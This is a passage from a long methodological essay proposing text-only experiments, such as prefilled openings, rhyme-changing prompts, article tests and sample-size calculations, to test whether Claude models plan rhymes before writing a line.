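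The same representation can be both a breadcrumb and a plan. If "rabbit" makes "like" more probable, then the "rabbit" representation helps with the current prediction when Claude writes "like". It could therefore have developed without pre-caching and still meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan, which is about what a representation does. Wu and colleagues ask what kind of training signal produced it. Readers can't tell that from couplets, because both kinds of training could lead to the same text.

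### The four claims against text-only evidence

The shaping claim can be tested most directly from text, since it is about the words of the line. The sound claim is partly testable, because a model can't fit the opening of a line to a rhyme without using some information about the sound. The word claim is much harder to test because outsiders can't change the planned word without also changing the text.

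Text alone can't show whether Claude keeps its planned rhyme at the newline. At later positions, Claude can get the rhyme from the newline or directly from "it" in "grab it", and can write the same line either way. In Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, where Maar and colleagues could redirect the rhyme from either position, the effects on the text were similar. Replacing the line break with a slash wouldn't help, since it would show how Claude handles slashes, not where it keeps a plan when there is a line break.

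| Claim | Text could support it | Text could weaken it | Text can never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: Claude holds the rhyme sound before the line begins | The first words of the line change with the required rhyme when the meaning stays the same | The rhyme affects only the last few words, across many couplets | Whether Claude holds a sound that it doesn't yet use |
| Word: Claude also holds a specific word | Only indirectly: openings suit particular words in the rhyme family, and change when those words become unavailable | Openings fit all the words in the rhyme family equally well | Whether Claude represented "rabbit" before writing the line |
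| Shaping: the planned word influences the middle of the line | Openings shift towards phrases that lead to the new rhyme, and regeneration recovers the rhyme family more often than chance | Openings stay the same when the rhyme changes, with enough samples to detect a modest shift | Whether the influence came from a represented word or from learned associations between first lines and openings |
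| Newline: the plan is at the newline token | Nothing | Nothing | Which token position carries the plan |

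## Forcing part of the line through prefill

With prefill, a researcher can write the opening of Claude's second line and have Claude finish it. For example, the researcher might give Claude "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a line break, and then "His hunger was a". Putting the same opening after a different first line shows how much the first line still matters once the opening is fixed. No published study seems to have tried this on Claude's rhymes, so the designs below are proposals, and their continuations illustrate what Claude could write.

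### Which models a researcher can still test

Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that made the carrot couplet famous, from its API on 19 February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*, and requests for it now fail. Researchers who want to repeat the couplet on that model can apply for continued access through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, according to *Claude Platform* (2026), the company's log of API changes.

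Cloud companies that resell Claude set their own retirement schedules. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists 3.5 Haiku as restricted to existing customers, with a shutdown date of 5 July 2026. The dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle* apply only to Amazon's Bedrock service and may differ from Anthropic's, so some Bedrock customers may still have access to the model. A test request would show whether a given account does. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models available again.

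The newer models are easy to access, but most reject prefill. Opus 4.6 dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list prefill as a possible cause of errors when a developer moves code from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, which implies that Haiku 4.5 still accepts it. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also predate the change. The retirement date below for Opus 4.5 comes from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks product lifecycles.

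| Model | Prefill | Reasoning before the reply | Status on Anthropic's API in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Off unless requested | Active, no retirement date announced |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Accepted | Off unless requested | Retires 30 November 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | Accepted | Off unless requested | Retires 22 January 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | Rejected | Off unless requested | Active until at least February 2027 |
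| Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error | On by default | Active until at least October 2027 |
| Fable 5 | Rejected | Always on | Active until at least June 2027 |

Sonnet 4.5 would have been the best choice because researchers could have compared a prefill result with internal evidence from the same model. It was the main subject of the study in which Anthropic's researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in a couplet about a soldier. Haiku 4.5 is the practical option for a study that starts now. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and according to AWS's *Claude Haiku 4.5*, Bedrock customers get a legacy period of at least six months. But Anthropic has published no account of how Haiku 4.5 plans its rhymes, so a prefill result would be evidence about a model related to the one in the original study.

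Reasoning has to be off, whether or not the test uses prefill, because a model that reasons before it replies can draft the whole couplet in its reasoning. If it does, the test can't show whether the model plans within its activations. Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 always reason. According to Anthropic, developers can turn reasoning off in Opus 5, but only at its lower effort settings.

These tests need a sampling temperature of 1, which has long been the default, so a researcher can leave the setting alone. Anthropic removed the setting in the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and even under earlier versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value other than the default. Haiku 4.5 still accepts a chosen temperature if the request specifies an earlier version. The change matters more to anyone who wants the single most likely line, as Anthropic used for the carrot couplet.

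Some newer models also add a text watermark, a hidden statistical mark that identifies the text as Claude's. The November release notes list Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 among them, but not Haiku 4.5. On Sonnet 4.6 the mark may be missing when a request changes the temperature, which suggests that it affects which tokens are chosen. If so, word frequencies in a large sample might differ slightly from the model's own probabilities.

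The tests would need fewer samples if they could use token probabilities, but Anthropic's release notes since late 2025 don't appear to mention any way to get them. The designs below count sampled completions instead.

Anthropic's documentation has in the past ruled out prefills that end in whitespace, including line breaks. If the rule still applies to Haiku 4.5, the researcher can't end the prefill at the newline and let Claude write the entire second line. Instead, the prefill can end at "grab it", so that Claude adds the line break itself, or it can include at least one word of the second line. In the second case, it should end right after a word, without a trailing space, because Claude's next token usually contains the space. In an example from Anthropic, Claude continues the prefill "Hello, my name is" with " Claude", including the leading space.

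### Why a forced opening is informative

Forced words come after the newline, so they change the text Claude must continue from without changing the newline's activations or any plan stored in them.

In ordinary sampling, the planned rhyme and the words leading up to it change together. A prefilled opening doesn't depend on Claude's preferences, so the researcher can keep it the same while changing the first line.

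Language models have no hidden state apart from what they compute from the text. So if Claude would sometimes write "His hunger was a powerful" by itself, forcing those words gives the same distribution of endings as collecting the free lines that begin that way. For such openings, prefill only reduces the number of samples needed. If Claude uses an opening once in a hundred lines, collecting it 390 times would take about 39,000 free samples but only 390 requests with prefill.

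It follows that forced openings after a single first line can't show which came first, the ending or the route, for the same reason that free couplets can't. The useful comparison keeps the opening and replaces the first line. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two first lines with similar meanings and different rhyme sounds, let $y$ be the forced opening, and let $w$ be the next word. An improviser chooses $w$ without regard to the rhyme, so as long as $w$ isn't the last word of the line,

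$$P(w \mid x, y) = P(w \mid x', y)$$

A planner can break this equality, because a word that leads towards "rabbit" may not lead towards "treat". The words between the end of the prefill and the rhyme word are therefore much more informative than the rhyme word itself, which both a planner and an improviser will try to make rhyme.

Prefill also makes this comparison cleaner. If two lines Claude writes freely differ in their first word, their later words will differ too, because each word has to fit the one before. With the opening fixed, a difference in the next word can only come from the first line, though the cause could be that line's meaning or wording instead of its rhyme.

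### Where to put the first line

Giving Claude the first line in the user's message and prefilling only the opening of the second would weaken the link to Anthropic's experiment. The API places tokens between the user's message and Claude's reply to mark the change of speaker. One of these tokens would then come just before "His", and the newline after "grab it" would be missing or further back. Claude could store a plan in a different place, or treat the task as answering somebody else's line.

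The first line should therefore be in Claude's turn as well. The user's message asks for a rhyming couplet and stays the same throughout the study. The prefill contains the first line, a single newline, and the opening of the second line, so the newline directly precedes the second line, as it did in the carrot experiment. Claude is also less likely to introduce the poem, repeat the first line, or comment on it, any of which would spoil the completion.

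Small formatting details have to stay constant too. A double line break may be a different token from a single one, and a comma after "grab it" may merge with what follows. Newer Claude models split text into tokens differently, so if the researcher later wants to compare models, it is safer to cut the line at whole words than at tokens.

### Cutting the line after each word

In the simplest design, the researcher cuts "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" after each of its first six words and resamples the rest, as Bigelow and colleagues did with GPT-3.5's answers. For each cut, the researcher records the next word and the final word.

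The control uses the same six openings after "He saw a carrot and stopped to eat". The scene is nearly the same, but the line now has to end on a word like "treat", "sweet" or "feet". A second control, "He saw a bargain and had to grab it", keeps the original rhyme sound but changes the topic. It shows how much changing the topic alone affects the next word, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of the rhyme.

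One cut comes after "His hunger was". If the carrot line ends in "grab it" and Claude is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" or "habit", "like" and "a" should both be common next words. If the carrot line ends in "stopped to eat", the balance should change, perhaps towards words that lead to "hard to beat". An improviser would choose the next word from the scene and the grammar, so it should continue the same way after both carrot lines.

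The two accounts make the same predictions at the last cut. After "like a starving", Claude only has to supply a noun. Both a planner and an improviser can look back at "grab it" and write "rabbit", and both should write something else when the first line ends in "stopped to eat" instead. Both accounts also predict that most of the completed lines will rhyme at every cut. These results would confirm that Claude can rhyme from a prefill, which is worth checking, but they wouldn't be evidence of planning.

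The cuts between those points can show when the rhyme begins to matter. If the next word is the same for both sounds after "His hunger was" but differs after "His hunger was like a", the rhyme affects the adjective but not the comparison. That would fit a model that starts using the rhyme only near the end of the line. The experimenter has to choose the decisive cut in advance, though, because testing six cuts is more likely to produce a false difference than testing one.

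### An opening that suits another rhyme

The second design forces Claude towards an ending other than "rabbit". The natural opening is "His hunger was a powerful", because Claude 3.5 Haiku finished that line with "habit" when Anthropic suppressed the model's plan for "rabbit".

This is a poor test. A model that plans with "habit" among its candidates will write "habit". A model that improvises needs a noun that can be powerful and rhymes with "grab it", so it will write "habit" too. With "stopped to eat" as the control, "habit" should become rare and a word like "heat" more common, whether or not the model plans. Only a line that skips "habit" and ends on "rabbit", such as "His hunger was a powerful thing for a rabbit", would favour planning. A few such lines might appear if "rabbit" is much the stronger candidate, but their absence would mean little, since a model that plans with both rhymes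 as candidates can use the one that fits.

The design is much better with one word removed, so that the prefill ends at "His hunger was a" and Claude has to choose the adjective. "Powerful", "nasty" and "daily" all go well with "habit". If such adjectives are more common after "grab it" than after "stopped to eat", the rhyme has affected a word that doesn't have to rhyme. A model that improvises would draw its adjectives from the same distribution in both cases and look for a rhyme afterwards.

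A researcher who decides which adjectives suit "habit" after reading the completions will probably find what they expect. One solution is to compare the full distributions of next words without classifying them. Another is to show each adjective to raters who don't know which first line it followed, and ask them to choose the most natural noun from a fixed list.

A different opening can test whether the plan is about particular words. "The garden was a place he longed to" leads easily to "inhabit", which rhymes with "grab it" but was not one of the two candidates that Anthropic named. A model with a fixed plan to end on "rabbit" might write "longed to explore like a rabbit", while a model that searches for any rhyme when it needs one should often stop at "inhabit". But a model that plans can also compute new candidates after reading the forced words, so frequent use of "inhabit" would be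 evidence against a fixed plan for one word, but not against flexible planning.

### The appended "is"

The closest published analogue is a small experiment by Maar and colleagues on an open model, Gemma-3-27B, which did not involve poetry. They gave the model a question whose answer affects the verb before it. If the answer is going to be "1", the verb should be "is". A model that writes "is" because it is going to answer "1" is planning backwards across several tokens.

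On one prompt, steering reportedly led the model to write "is" in 93% of cases and to answer "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead appended "is" to the prompt without steering, the model reportedly never answered "1".

Appending "is" is the same kind of intervention as a prefill. Because it failed, the steering result can't be explained by steering merely making "is" more likely and the answer then following from the grammar. Something other than the visible word must have produced the steered answer. Even with steering, at least 35% of the runs contained "is" but didn't end in "1", so the verb alone didn't determine the answer.

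The experiment shows that a forced word may have little effect when the rest of the model's state favours a different ending. By analogy, if "a" is forced after "His hunger was", Claude might still end the line with "rabbit" rather than "habit", as in "a match for any rabbit". A high rate of such lines would show that the choice between "like" and "a" doesn't fix the ending, even if the two words strongly predict it in lines Claude writes freely.

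The analogy is loose in some ways. It rests on a single prompt, and a question usually has a right answer that competes with the one the researcher is trying to produce, whereas a couplet can end well in several ways. "Is" also narrows the possible endings far less than "a powerful" does. Most importantly, outsiders can append words to Claude's response but can't steer the model, and the appended word was informative because there were steered runs to compare. Replacing the first line is the closest substitute, but it changes the meaning of the prompt as well as any plan.

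### An opening that leads away from the rhyme

The third design gives Claude an opening whose most natural continuation doesn't rhyme. For example, "He crunched it up and licked his" almost has to be followed by "lips". Claude can end the line with "lips" and lose the rhyme, force in a rhyming word that makes little sense, or write "lips" and continue until it reaches a rhyme.

After "grab it", a planner might complete the line as "licked his lips like a rabbit", and after the control line "stopped to eat", as "licked his lips and stamped his feet". The two continuations differ from their first word, "like" or "and", because each prepares for its own ending. An improviser would extend the line in much the same way in both cases and then try to rhyme. It should also fail to rhyme more often, because some of its extensions will leave no rhyming word that fits.

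Both carrot lines require a detour here, so unlike with the "habit" opening, the comparison isn't between an easy rhyme and a hard one. A further control can check that "lips" has the expected effect and that Claude stops when the couplet is complete. After "He saw a carrot with leafy tips", the word "lips" completes the couplet, so most lines should end there. If Claude keeps going anyway, the opening is probably too short to make a full line, and the detours in the other conditions are partly due to rhythm.

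Planning and improvisation can both explain a high overall rate of rhyme, since an improviser that has written "licked his lips" can keep extending the line until a rhyme fits. A low rate wouldn't refute planning either, because Claude may have planned "rabbit" at the newline and then dropped the plan when the prefill took the line in an unexpected direction. Recovering from a bad opening takes some flexibility as well as a plan.

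The researcher should record the length of the detour for the same reason. A one-word repair such as "licked his lips, rabbit" looks like a rhyme added at the last moment. A detour of four or five words gives Claude room to prepare the rhyme, and more places where the two first lines can lead to different words. The researcher should set a length limit before collecting data, because a model with no limit will eventually reach a rhyme.

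### How many completions and how many poems

Suppose "like" follows "His hunger was" in 55% of completions after one first line and in 45% after the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.495}{0.01} \approx 390$$

completions for each first line. Rates near 50% are the hardest case. Telling 5% from 15% takes only about 140 per condition, while a difference of five points near 50% takes about 1,570.

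These numbers apply to one couplet. A difference could come from an association between eating and hunger that is specific to those lines, so each poem, not each completion, counts as one independent unit.

A study of many poems should calculate one difference per poem and then test whether the average is above zero. If the true difference varies between poems with standard deviation $\tau$, and each poem gets $S$ completions per condition, the number of poems needed to detect an average difference $\delta$ is about

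$$K = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,\tau^2 + 2p(1-p)/S\,\big]}{\delta^2}$$

More completions shrink only the second term in the brackets. Nobody knows $\tau$ for Claude's couplets. If it is 15 percentage points, with $p$ near 50% and an average difference of ten points, the requirements are as follows:

| Completions per poem and condition | Poems needed | Total completions per condition |
|---|---|---|
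| 1 | 410 | 410 |
| 20 | 38 | 760 |
| 50 | 26 | 1,300 |
| 390 | 19 | 7,410 |

Going from 20 completions per poem to 390 halves the number of poems needed but requires almost ten times as much sampling in total. A sensible plan would be to run a pilot study to estimate $\tau$, then use about 40 poems with 20 completions each. When there are few poems, the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed, so it is best to add two or three.

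Averaging results across poems also requires choosing which word to measure in each poem and which first line should make it more common. "Like" may be more common after one sound in the carrot couplet, but there is no reason to expect the same word to matter in a poem about the sea. For each poem, the researcher can use a pilot sample to find the next word whose frequency differs most between the two first lines, then measure that difference, in the same direction, in fresh completions. Choosing the word and testing it on the same data would produce a positive difference even if the model did not plan its rhymes.

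Sampling from Haiku 4.5 costs about two dollars. Cutting 38 lines at six points, with two first lines and 20 completions each, takes 9,120 requests. Each request uses roughly 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens, for which Anthropic charges $1 and $5 per million. Writing the 38 pairs of first lines is harder, because the lines in each pair must mean nearly the same thing, end on different sounds, and fit the same opening of the second line.

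### Whether Claude treats the forced words as its own

These designs assume that Claude continues a forced opening as it would continue its own. This is a safe assumption for an opening that Claude often writes anyway, because the model computes the same activations from the same tokens whether it sampled them or the researcher supplied them.

Claude can notice when a prefilled opening is unusual, because a model that has learned to predict text can recognise a line it would have been very unlikely to write. It might then start the line again, correct the opening, or continue like a less skilled poet. Any of these could reduce the rhyme's influence on the middle of the line, and the researcher could then mistake Claude's reaction to the prefilled words for a lack of planning.

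Anthropic's 2025 experiments on introspection suggest that Claude can sometimes notice prefilled words. The researchers prefilled a reply with a word unrelated to the prompt, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When they also injected a representation of the word into the activations from before the reply, Claude became more likely to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on how odd the word looked in the text.

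That experiment shows that a mismatch between the forced words and the earlier activations can affect what Claude writes later. If Claude holds "rabbit" at the newline, an opening that leads elsewhere creates that kind of mismatch. But the experiment involved asking Claude about a word after the fact, so it doesn't show that Claude makes a similar check while it continues a line of verse, or that such a check would change the rhyme.

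The best protection is to use openings that Claude wrote itself. The researcher lets Claude complete each first line freely, cuts the second lines partway through, and places every opening after both first lines. Each first line is then followed by some openings written for it and some written for the other, which balances the strangeness of borrowed words across conditions. If all the openings had been written for the carrot line, only the controls would contain borrowed words.

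Borrowed openings will probably lead to fewer rhymes. This may be because they are strange in their new context, or because Claude wrote them to set up a different rhyme sound. To separate these explanations, some of the borrowed openings should come from poems on another topic with the same rhyme sound. For example, an opening written after "He saw a bargain and had to grab it" is about as foreign to the carrot poem as one written after "He saw a bargain and crossed the street". But if Claude was preparing a rhyme when it wrote them, the "grab it" opening was meant to lead to "rabbit", "habit" or a similar word, and the other to a different sound. If Claude finds a rhyme with "grab it" more often after the "grab it" opening, strangeness alone is an unlikely explanation.

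Completions in which Claude comments on the line or starts a new poem can't be scored for rhyme, but these rejections should still be reported. Leaving them out without saying so could bias the comparison, because Claude may do this more often after one first line than after the other. The openings with the most rejections are probably the ones Claude treated least like its own words.

Anthropic's experiment also suggests an easier test that targets the planned word directly. A researcher could prefill the whole couplet with different endings, such as "rabbit" and "habit", and ask Claude whether it meant to write the last word. If the answer depends on activations from before the second line, Claude should accept a planned word more readily than an unplanned one that rhymes and fits equally well. But it is hard to ensure that both words fit equally well. If they don't, Claude can judge from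 the finished text which word a poet would more likely have meant, and a model without any plan could give the same answers.

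## Changing the rhyme the model has to meet

A researcher can also change the rhyme through an ordinary prompt, which works on Claude models that reject prefill. One of these is Opus 4.6, where Anthropic's researchers have found signs of "rabbit" at the newline. Outsiders could therefore compare their own results with internal evidence from the same model. Reasoning has to be off, as with prefill. Nobody seems to have published such a test on Claude's rhymes, so the designs below are proposals and their sample lines are invented.

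The prompt should ask Claude to copy the first line and then add the second. This puts the first line and the newline in Claude's own reply, as prefill would. Hanna and Ameisen used a similar instruction in a grammar task, where Qwen-3 did better when they asked it to repeat a sentence and finish it than when they had it continue directly from the sentence. If Claude alters the first line, the researcher has to discard that reply and report how often this happened.

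### Measuring the openings

Without prefill, two second lines can differ from their first word, so the test needs a measure of whole openings. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens two versions of a line shared before they diverged. That idea adapts well. Let $A$ and $C$ be two sets of second lines, written to different rhyme sounds, and let $\bar s$ be the average number of opening words that two lines share, up to a limit of four. Comparing pairs within each set with pairs across the sets gives, on average,

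$$G = \tfrac12(\bar s_{AA} + \bar s_{CC}) - \bar s_{AC} = \tfrac12 \sum_u \big[P_A(u) - P_C(u)\big]^2$$

where the sum covers every opening $u$ of one to four words, and $P_A(u)$ is the probability that a line in $A$ begins with $u$. If the rhyme has no effect on the openings, $G$ is zero apart from sampling noise. If "His" begins 60% of the lines in one set and 40% in the other, and "He" begins the rest, the first word alone contributes 0.04. Shuffling the lines between the sets many times shows how large a value chance would produce. As with prefill, the study needs dozens of pairs of first lines.

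### The same words in a different order

First lines with matched meanings usually differ in wording as well as sound. Reordering a line avoids much of this problem:

- "The soldier walked alone at night"
- "Alone the soldier walked at night"
- "Alone at night the soldier walked"

All three lines contain the same six words. The next line must rhyme with "night" after the first two and with "walked" after the third. A planner should write similar openings after the two "night" lines and different ones after the "walked" line. An improviser's openings might change a little with the word order, but $G$ should be no larger between a "night" line and the "walked" line than between the two "night" lines.

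The main confound is the meaning of the last word. Claude might follow "walked" with more movement and "night" with more darkness, even if it ignored the sound.

### With and without a demand for rhyme

Asking for an unrhymed second line after the same three first lines measures that confound. The last word of each first line keeps its meaning, but the second line no longer has to match its sound. If $G$ between "night" and "walked" is just as large without the rhyme, the difference is not due to rhyming. A planner should show a larger $G$ when the second line has to rhyme, while an improviser should show about the same $G$ in both cases.

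Comparing the rhymed openings directly with the unrhymed ones would be a mistake, because unrhymed verse has its own style and its first words will probably differ whether or not Claude plans.

Claude may also rhyme without being asked. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, observes that AI models have difficulty writing verse without rhyme and regular metre. The prompt for the unrhymed control therefore has to forbid rhyme, and the researcher has to count the rhymes that appear anyway. The control is still imperfect, because a model could plan an ending that doesn't rhyme.

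A better version requires a rhyme in both conditions and changes only which line Claude must rhyme with. The prompt gives two lines about one scene, such as "He saw a carrot by the garden gate" and "The farmer slept and never heard a sound". Claude then has to write a third line that rhymes with the first line in one condition and the second in the other. The two prompts differ by a single word, so neither the scene nor the wording can explain a difference in how Claude's lines begin.

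Claude might still take "rhymes with the first" as a reason to return to the carrot. Choosing two lines about the same character would reduce this risk. The researcher should also swap the order of the lines in half the trials, so that Claude has to rhyme with each sound from both positions. If the openings still depend on the required sound, that would be good evidence for the sound claim but weaker evidence for the word claim, because planning for "-ate" in general might be enough to produce the same result.

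### Naming the last word

The prompt can also name the ending, with "The second line must end with the word 'rabbit'" in one condition and "habit" in place of "rabbit" in the other. If Claude writes towards the named word, comparisons such as "like a" should be more common before "rabbit", and phrases such as "a powerful" before "habit". A model that did not use the named word until the end of the line would begin the second line the same way in both conditions and often finish it awkwardly.

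The prompt gives Claude the target word here, so this test shows only that Claude can write towards a target it is given. The test is still a useful check on the others. If $G$ is close to zero even when the prompt names the word, the measure is too weak to detect planning, and a low value in the other tests is little evidence against planning.

Naming "rabbit" also brings rabbits into the poem, which could change the opening by itself. One way to control for this is to ask Claude to mention a rabbit somewhere in the line but end on "habit". If "like a" is as common in those lines as in lines that have to end on "rabbit", the topic explains the change in the opening.

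There seem to be no published figures on how reliably Claude ends a line on a required word. The nearest result is from *ABS* (2025), which asked OpenAI models for sentences containing given words in a given order. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o fell well short of full compliance, while o1, which reasons before it replies, reached 99.8%. Current models probably do better, but the gap is a reason to expect some failures when reasoning is off. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes rules about final words that a program can check, such as a rule that every sentence must end in a different word. As its title suggests, models can't follow many instructions at once, so the prompt should set as few other conditions as possible.

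### Removing the most likely word

Suppose Claude usually ends the carrot couplet with "rabbit" when no words are forbidden. The researcher then forbids "rabbit" and samples again. If Claude plans its rhymes and has "habit" as another candidate, it can write towards that word from the start, so fewer lines should contain a simile and the rhymes should stay good. If Claude improvises, it would still begin with "His hunger was like a starving", and would then have to use the forbidden word, lose the rhyme or end with something strange.

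The ban has its own confound, since mentioning a rabbit could make Claude write about rabbits or avoid animals altogether. A ban on "bunny" is a fair control, because it mentions the same animal without removing a rhyme.

An even cleaner test removes the word without naming it. One prompt can forbid a last word that begins with R, which rules out "rabbit", and the other a last word that begins with H, which rules out "habit". The first line and the rhyme sound stay the same. If Claude improvises, its openings should be the same under both rules. If they shift towards whichever word is still allowed, its choice of opening depends on more than the sound.

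This prompt-based test comes closest to testing the word claim, and it resembles the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers exchanged "fight" for "light". Unlike that experiment, it draws attention to the ending by setting a rule about the last word. Claude might think ahead because of the rule but not in an ordinary couplet.

### Large and small rhyme families

Some sounds have dozens of common rhymes and others have three or four. Suppose an improviser has written most of a line, and each word in the rhyme family has an independent chance $q$ of fitting what it wrote. With $K$ words in the family, the chance that at least one fits is

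$$1 - (1-q)^K$$

If $q$ is 10%, a family of 30 words gives a 96% chance and a family of three gives 27%. An improviser should therefore rhyme much less often, or much more awkwardly, when the family is small. A planner can choose the ending first and write a line to suit it, so its success rate should fall less. The planner's openings should also be more alike when the family is small, because they lead to fewer endings.

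Common words and familiar rhymes complicate this comparison. A small rhyme family can still be easy if the training text contains the same pair thousands of times, as with "love" and "above". A large family may contain only a few words that are often used as rhymes.

The best evidence on favourite rhymes comes from *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), a study of 1.1 million poems generated by 16 open models. The most common 1% of rhyme pairs made up between 30.7% and 49.8% of all rhymes, depending on the model. In a collection of 1,442 human poems the share was 11.87%, although that collection is far smaller and contains only published work. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The study didn't include Claude, but it would be unwise to build a test on "-ight" rhymes without checking whether Claude has the same habit.

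The size of a rhyme family should therefore depend on how often Claude uses each word, not on a rhyming dictionary. If $H$ is the entropy of Claude's endings for the family's sound across many other poems, the effective number of rhymes is $2^H$. When one word makes up 80% of the endings and four others share the rest equally, the five words count as about two.

Stock phrases can also make planning harder to detect. In the same collection, 16.8% of the poems by the Ministral models began "in twilight's hush". If Claude has openings it uses often, it may use them whatever the rhyme, and $G$ will be small even if Claude represents the rhyme from the start. Couplets are a good form to study in this respect because they had the least vocabulary in common of the 15 forms Matthews and Hamilton compared.

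The models also used a wide range of rhymes. Even the least varied one, Qwen3 4B, rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other. A capable model should therefore still be able to rhyme when a prompt bans the stock rhymes, and a line that ends on a rarer word is less likely to be recalled from an existing couplet.

### "An" before the rhyme word

English grammar sometimes reveals something about a word before it appears. "An" has to come before a vowel sound, so a model that writes "an owl" has either prepared for a word like "owl" or written "an" first and then found a word to fit.

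Hanna and Ameisen tested this in prose with descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". Of their 458 examples, 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", and the models in between improved with size.

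They also found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", raising the features to five times their normal activity made "an" more likely. The same changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default. "An" is also the more informative article in a couplet.

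A model can fail such a test even though it can work out the upcoming word. In a related task that involved subtraction, small Qwen-3 models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". They subtracted correctly but didn't use the answer to choose the verb. A lack of agreement is therefore weak evidence against planning.

The best models also made the opposite error, writing the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases even when Hanna and Ameisen had supplied the wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models sometimes planned so strongly for the noun that they ignored the grammar. But the description was still in the prompt, so a model could also have worked out "accountant" from it only after reading the wrong article.

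Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. They used 20 pairs of nouns, such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered each model from one noun towards the other at the end of the question. In all 23 open models, this shifted the use of "a" and "an" towards the article that the new noun required. This is compatible with the finding that small Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", because the two studies measured different things. A steered model can write "an" somewhat more often and still choose the wrong article most of the time. The question-answering prompts also included an example of each article.

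Neither result is about rhyme, but a researcher could test the idea on a couplet with two alternative first lines, "The woods were dark, the wind began to howl" and "The woods were dark, the wind began to moan". The prompt would tell Claude to begin the second line with "Above the path there sat". If Claude plans its rhymes, it might plan to end on "an owl" after "howl" and "a crone" after "moan", so it should write "an" more often after "howl". If it improvises, it should write "an" equally often after both.

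The count has to include every "an" that follows the fixed opening, not just those right before the rhyme word. Otherwise, even a model that improvises will appear to plan. After "howl", it can write "an" by chance and end the line at "owl". After "moan", it has to continue until it reaches a rhyme, perhaps with "an owl, alone", and that line would not be counted. The test also needs other sets of rhyming words in which some take "an" and others take "a", such as "hour" and "flower" or "oak" and "cloak", because "howl" may make "owl" more likely for reasons other than rhyme.

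The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the next word, so a positive result would also fit a model that settles on its rhyme just before the end of the line. The choice between "was" and "were" can come several words before the rhyme. After a first line that ends in "freeze", Claude might write "Around the house there were a hundred trees", and after one that ends in "free", "Around the house there was a single tree". If Claude plans ahead, changing the rhyme should shift the balance between the verbs, but it won't determine the verb every time, because "freeze" also rhymes with the singular "breeze".

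### Scoring the rhymes

All of these tests require knowing how often Claude rhymes in the first place, and published work doesn't seem to give a rate for any current Claude model. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand the sounds of Chinese, notes that most studies of generated poetry and lyrics deal with rhyme only in passing. Heuser analysed more than 15,000 AI-generated poems to study how formulaic they are, rather than how well a particular model meets a particular rhyme. The researcher should therefore measure Claude's rate in a pilot study.

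A program can do most of the scoring with a pronouncing dictionary, which lists the sounds of each word. Two words rhyme exactly if they match from the last stressed vowel onwards, as "night" and "light" do. In a vowel-only rhyme, the final consonants can differ. Qwen-3 8B followed a line ending in "breath" with one ending in "tread", which counts only under the looser rule. The choice of rule makes a large difference to the score. Qwen-3 14B completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel.

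Reporting both rates is best, because the strict rule counts a model that matches only the vowel as a failure, while the loose rule counts more accidental matches as successes. The researcher can estimate how many matches are accidental by pairing each first line with second lines written for other poems and scoring them in the same way.

A simple scorer fails on the carrot couplet. A program that compares only "it" with "rabbit" will either reject the rhyme or accept "rocket" as well, depending on how it treats the unstressed vowel. For endings like this, the scorer has to compare the whole phrase "grab it" with "rabbit".

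Dictionaries also lack some words, and a missing word should go to a human reader instead of counting as a failure. Repeated words need a rule too, since "night" matches "night" perfectly and language models do repeat rhyme words. In *PoeLM*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) filtered Spanish and Basque poems from a model trained for formal verse, and most of the poems they rejected had repeated a rhyme word.

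Words that the model splits into several tokens can cause other errors. Maar and colleagues found that 72% of the rhyme words in their data were single tokens for Gemma 2, but only 51% for Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Gemma 2 splits "despair" into "des" and "pair", for example. A reply that reaches its length limit after "des" would look like a failed rhyme, so the limit should be generous and the scoring should use whole words. Splitting also affects what counts as choosing an ending, because a model that has written "des" can still finish with a word other than "despair". When Maar and colleagues tested only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, their results changed little, although those words were slightly easier to rhyme.

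It would be simpler to check the rhymes with a dictionary, and a human reader for the doubtful cases, than to have Claude judge them. Language models are worse at recognising rhymes than their own verse suggests. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026), Claude was the best of three language models in four of seven languages, but none of the three matched rhymeTagger, a specialised program, in any language. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 correctly identified between 26.9% and 53.8% of rhymes in Modern Greek, depending on the prompt. Both tasks are harder than deciding whether two English words rhyme, so Claude would probably do better on couplets. But its accuracy in Greek varied so much with the prompt that its judgements would still need checking against human scores.

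## Steering and regeneration in 23 open models

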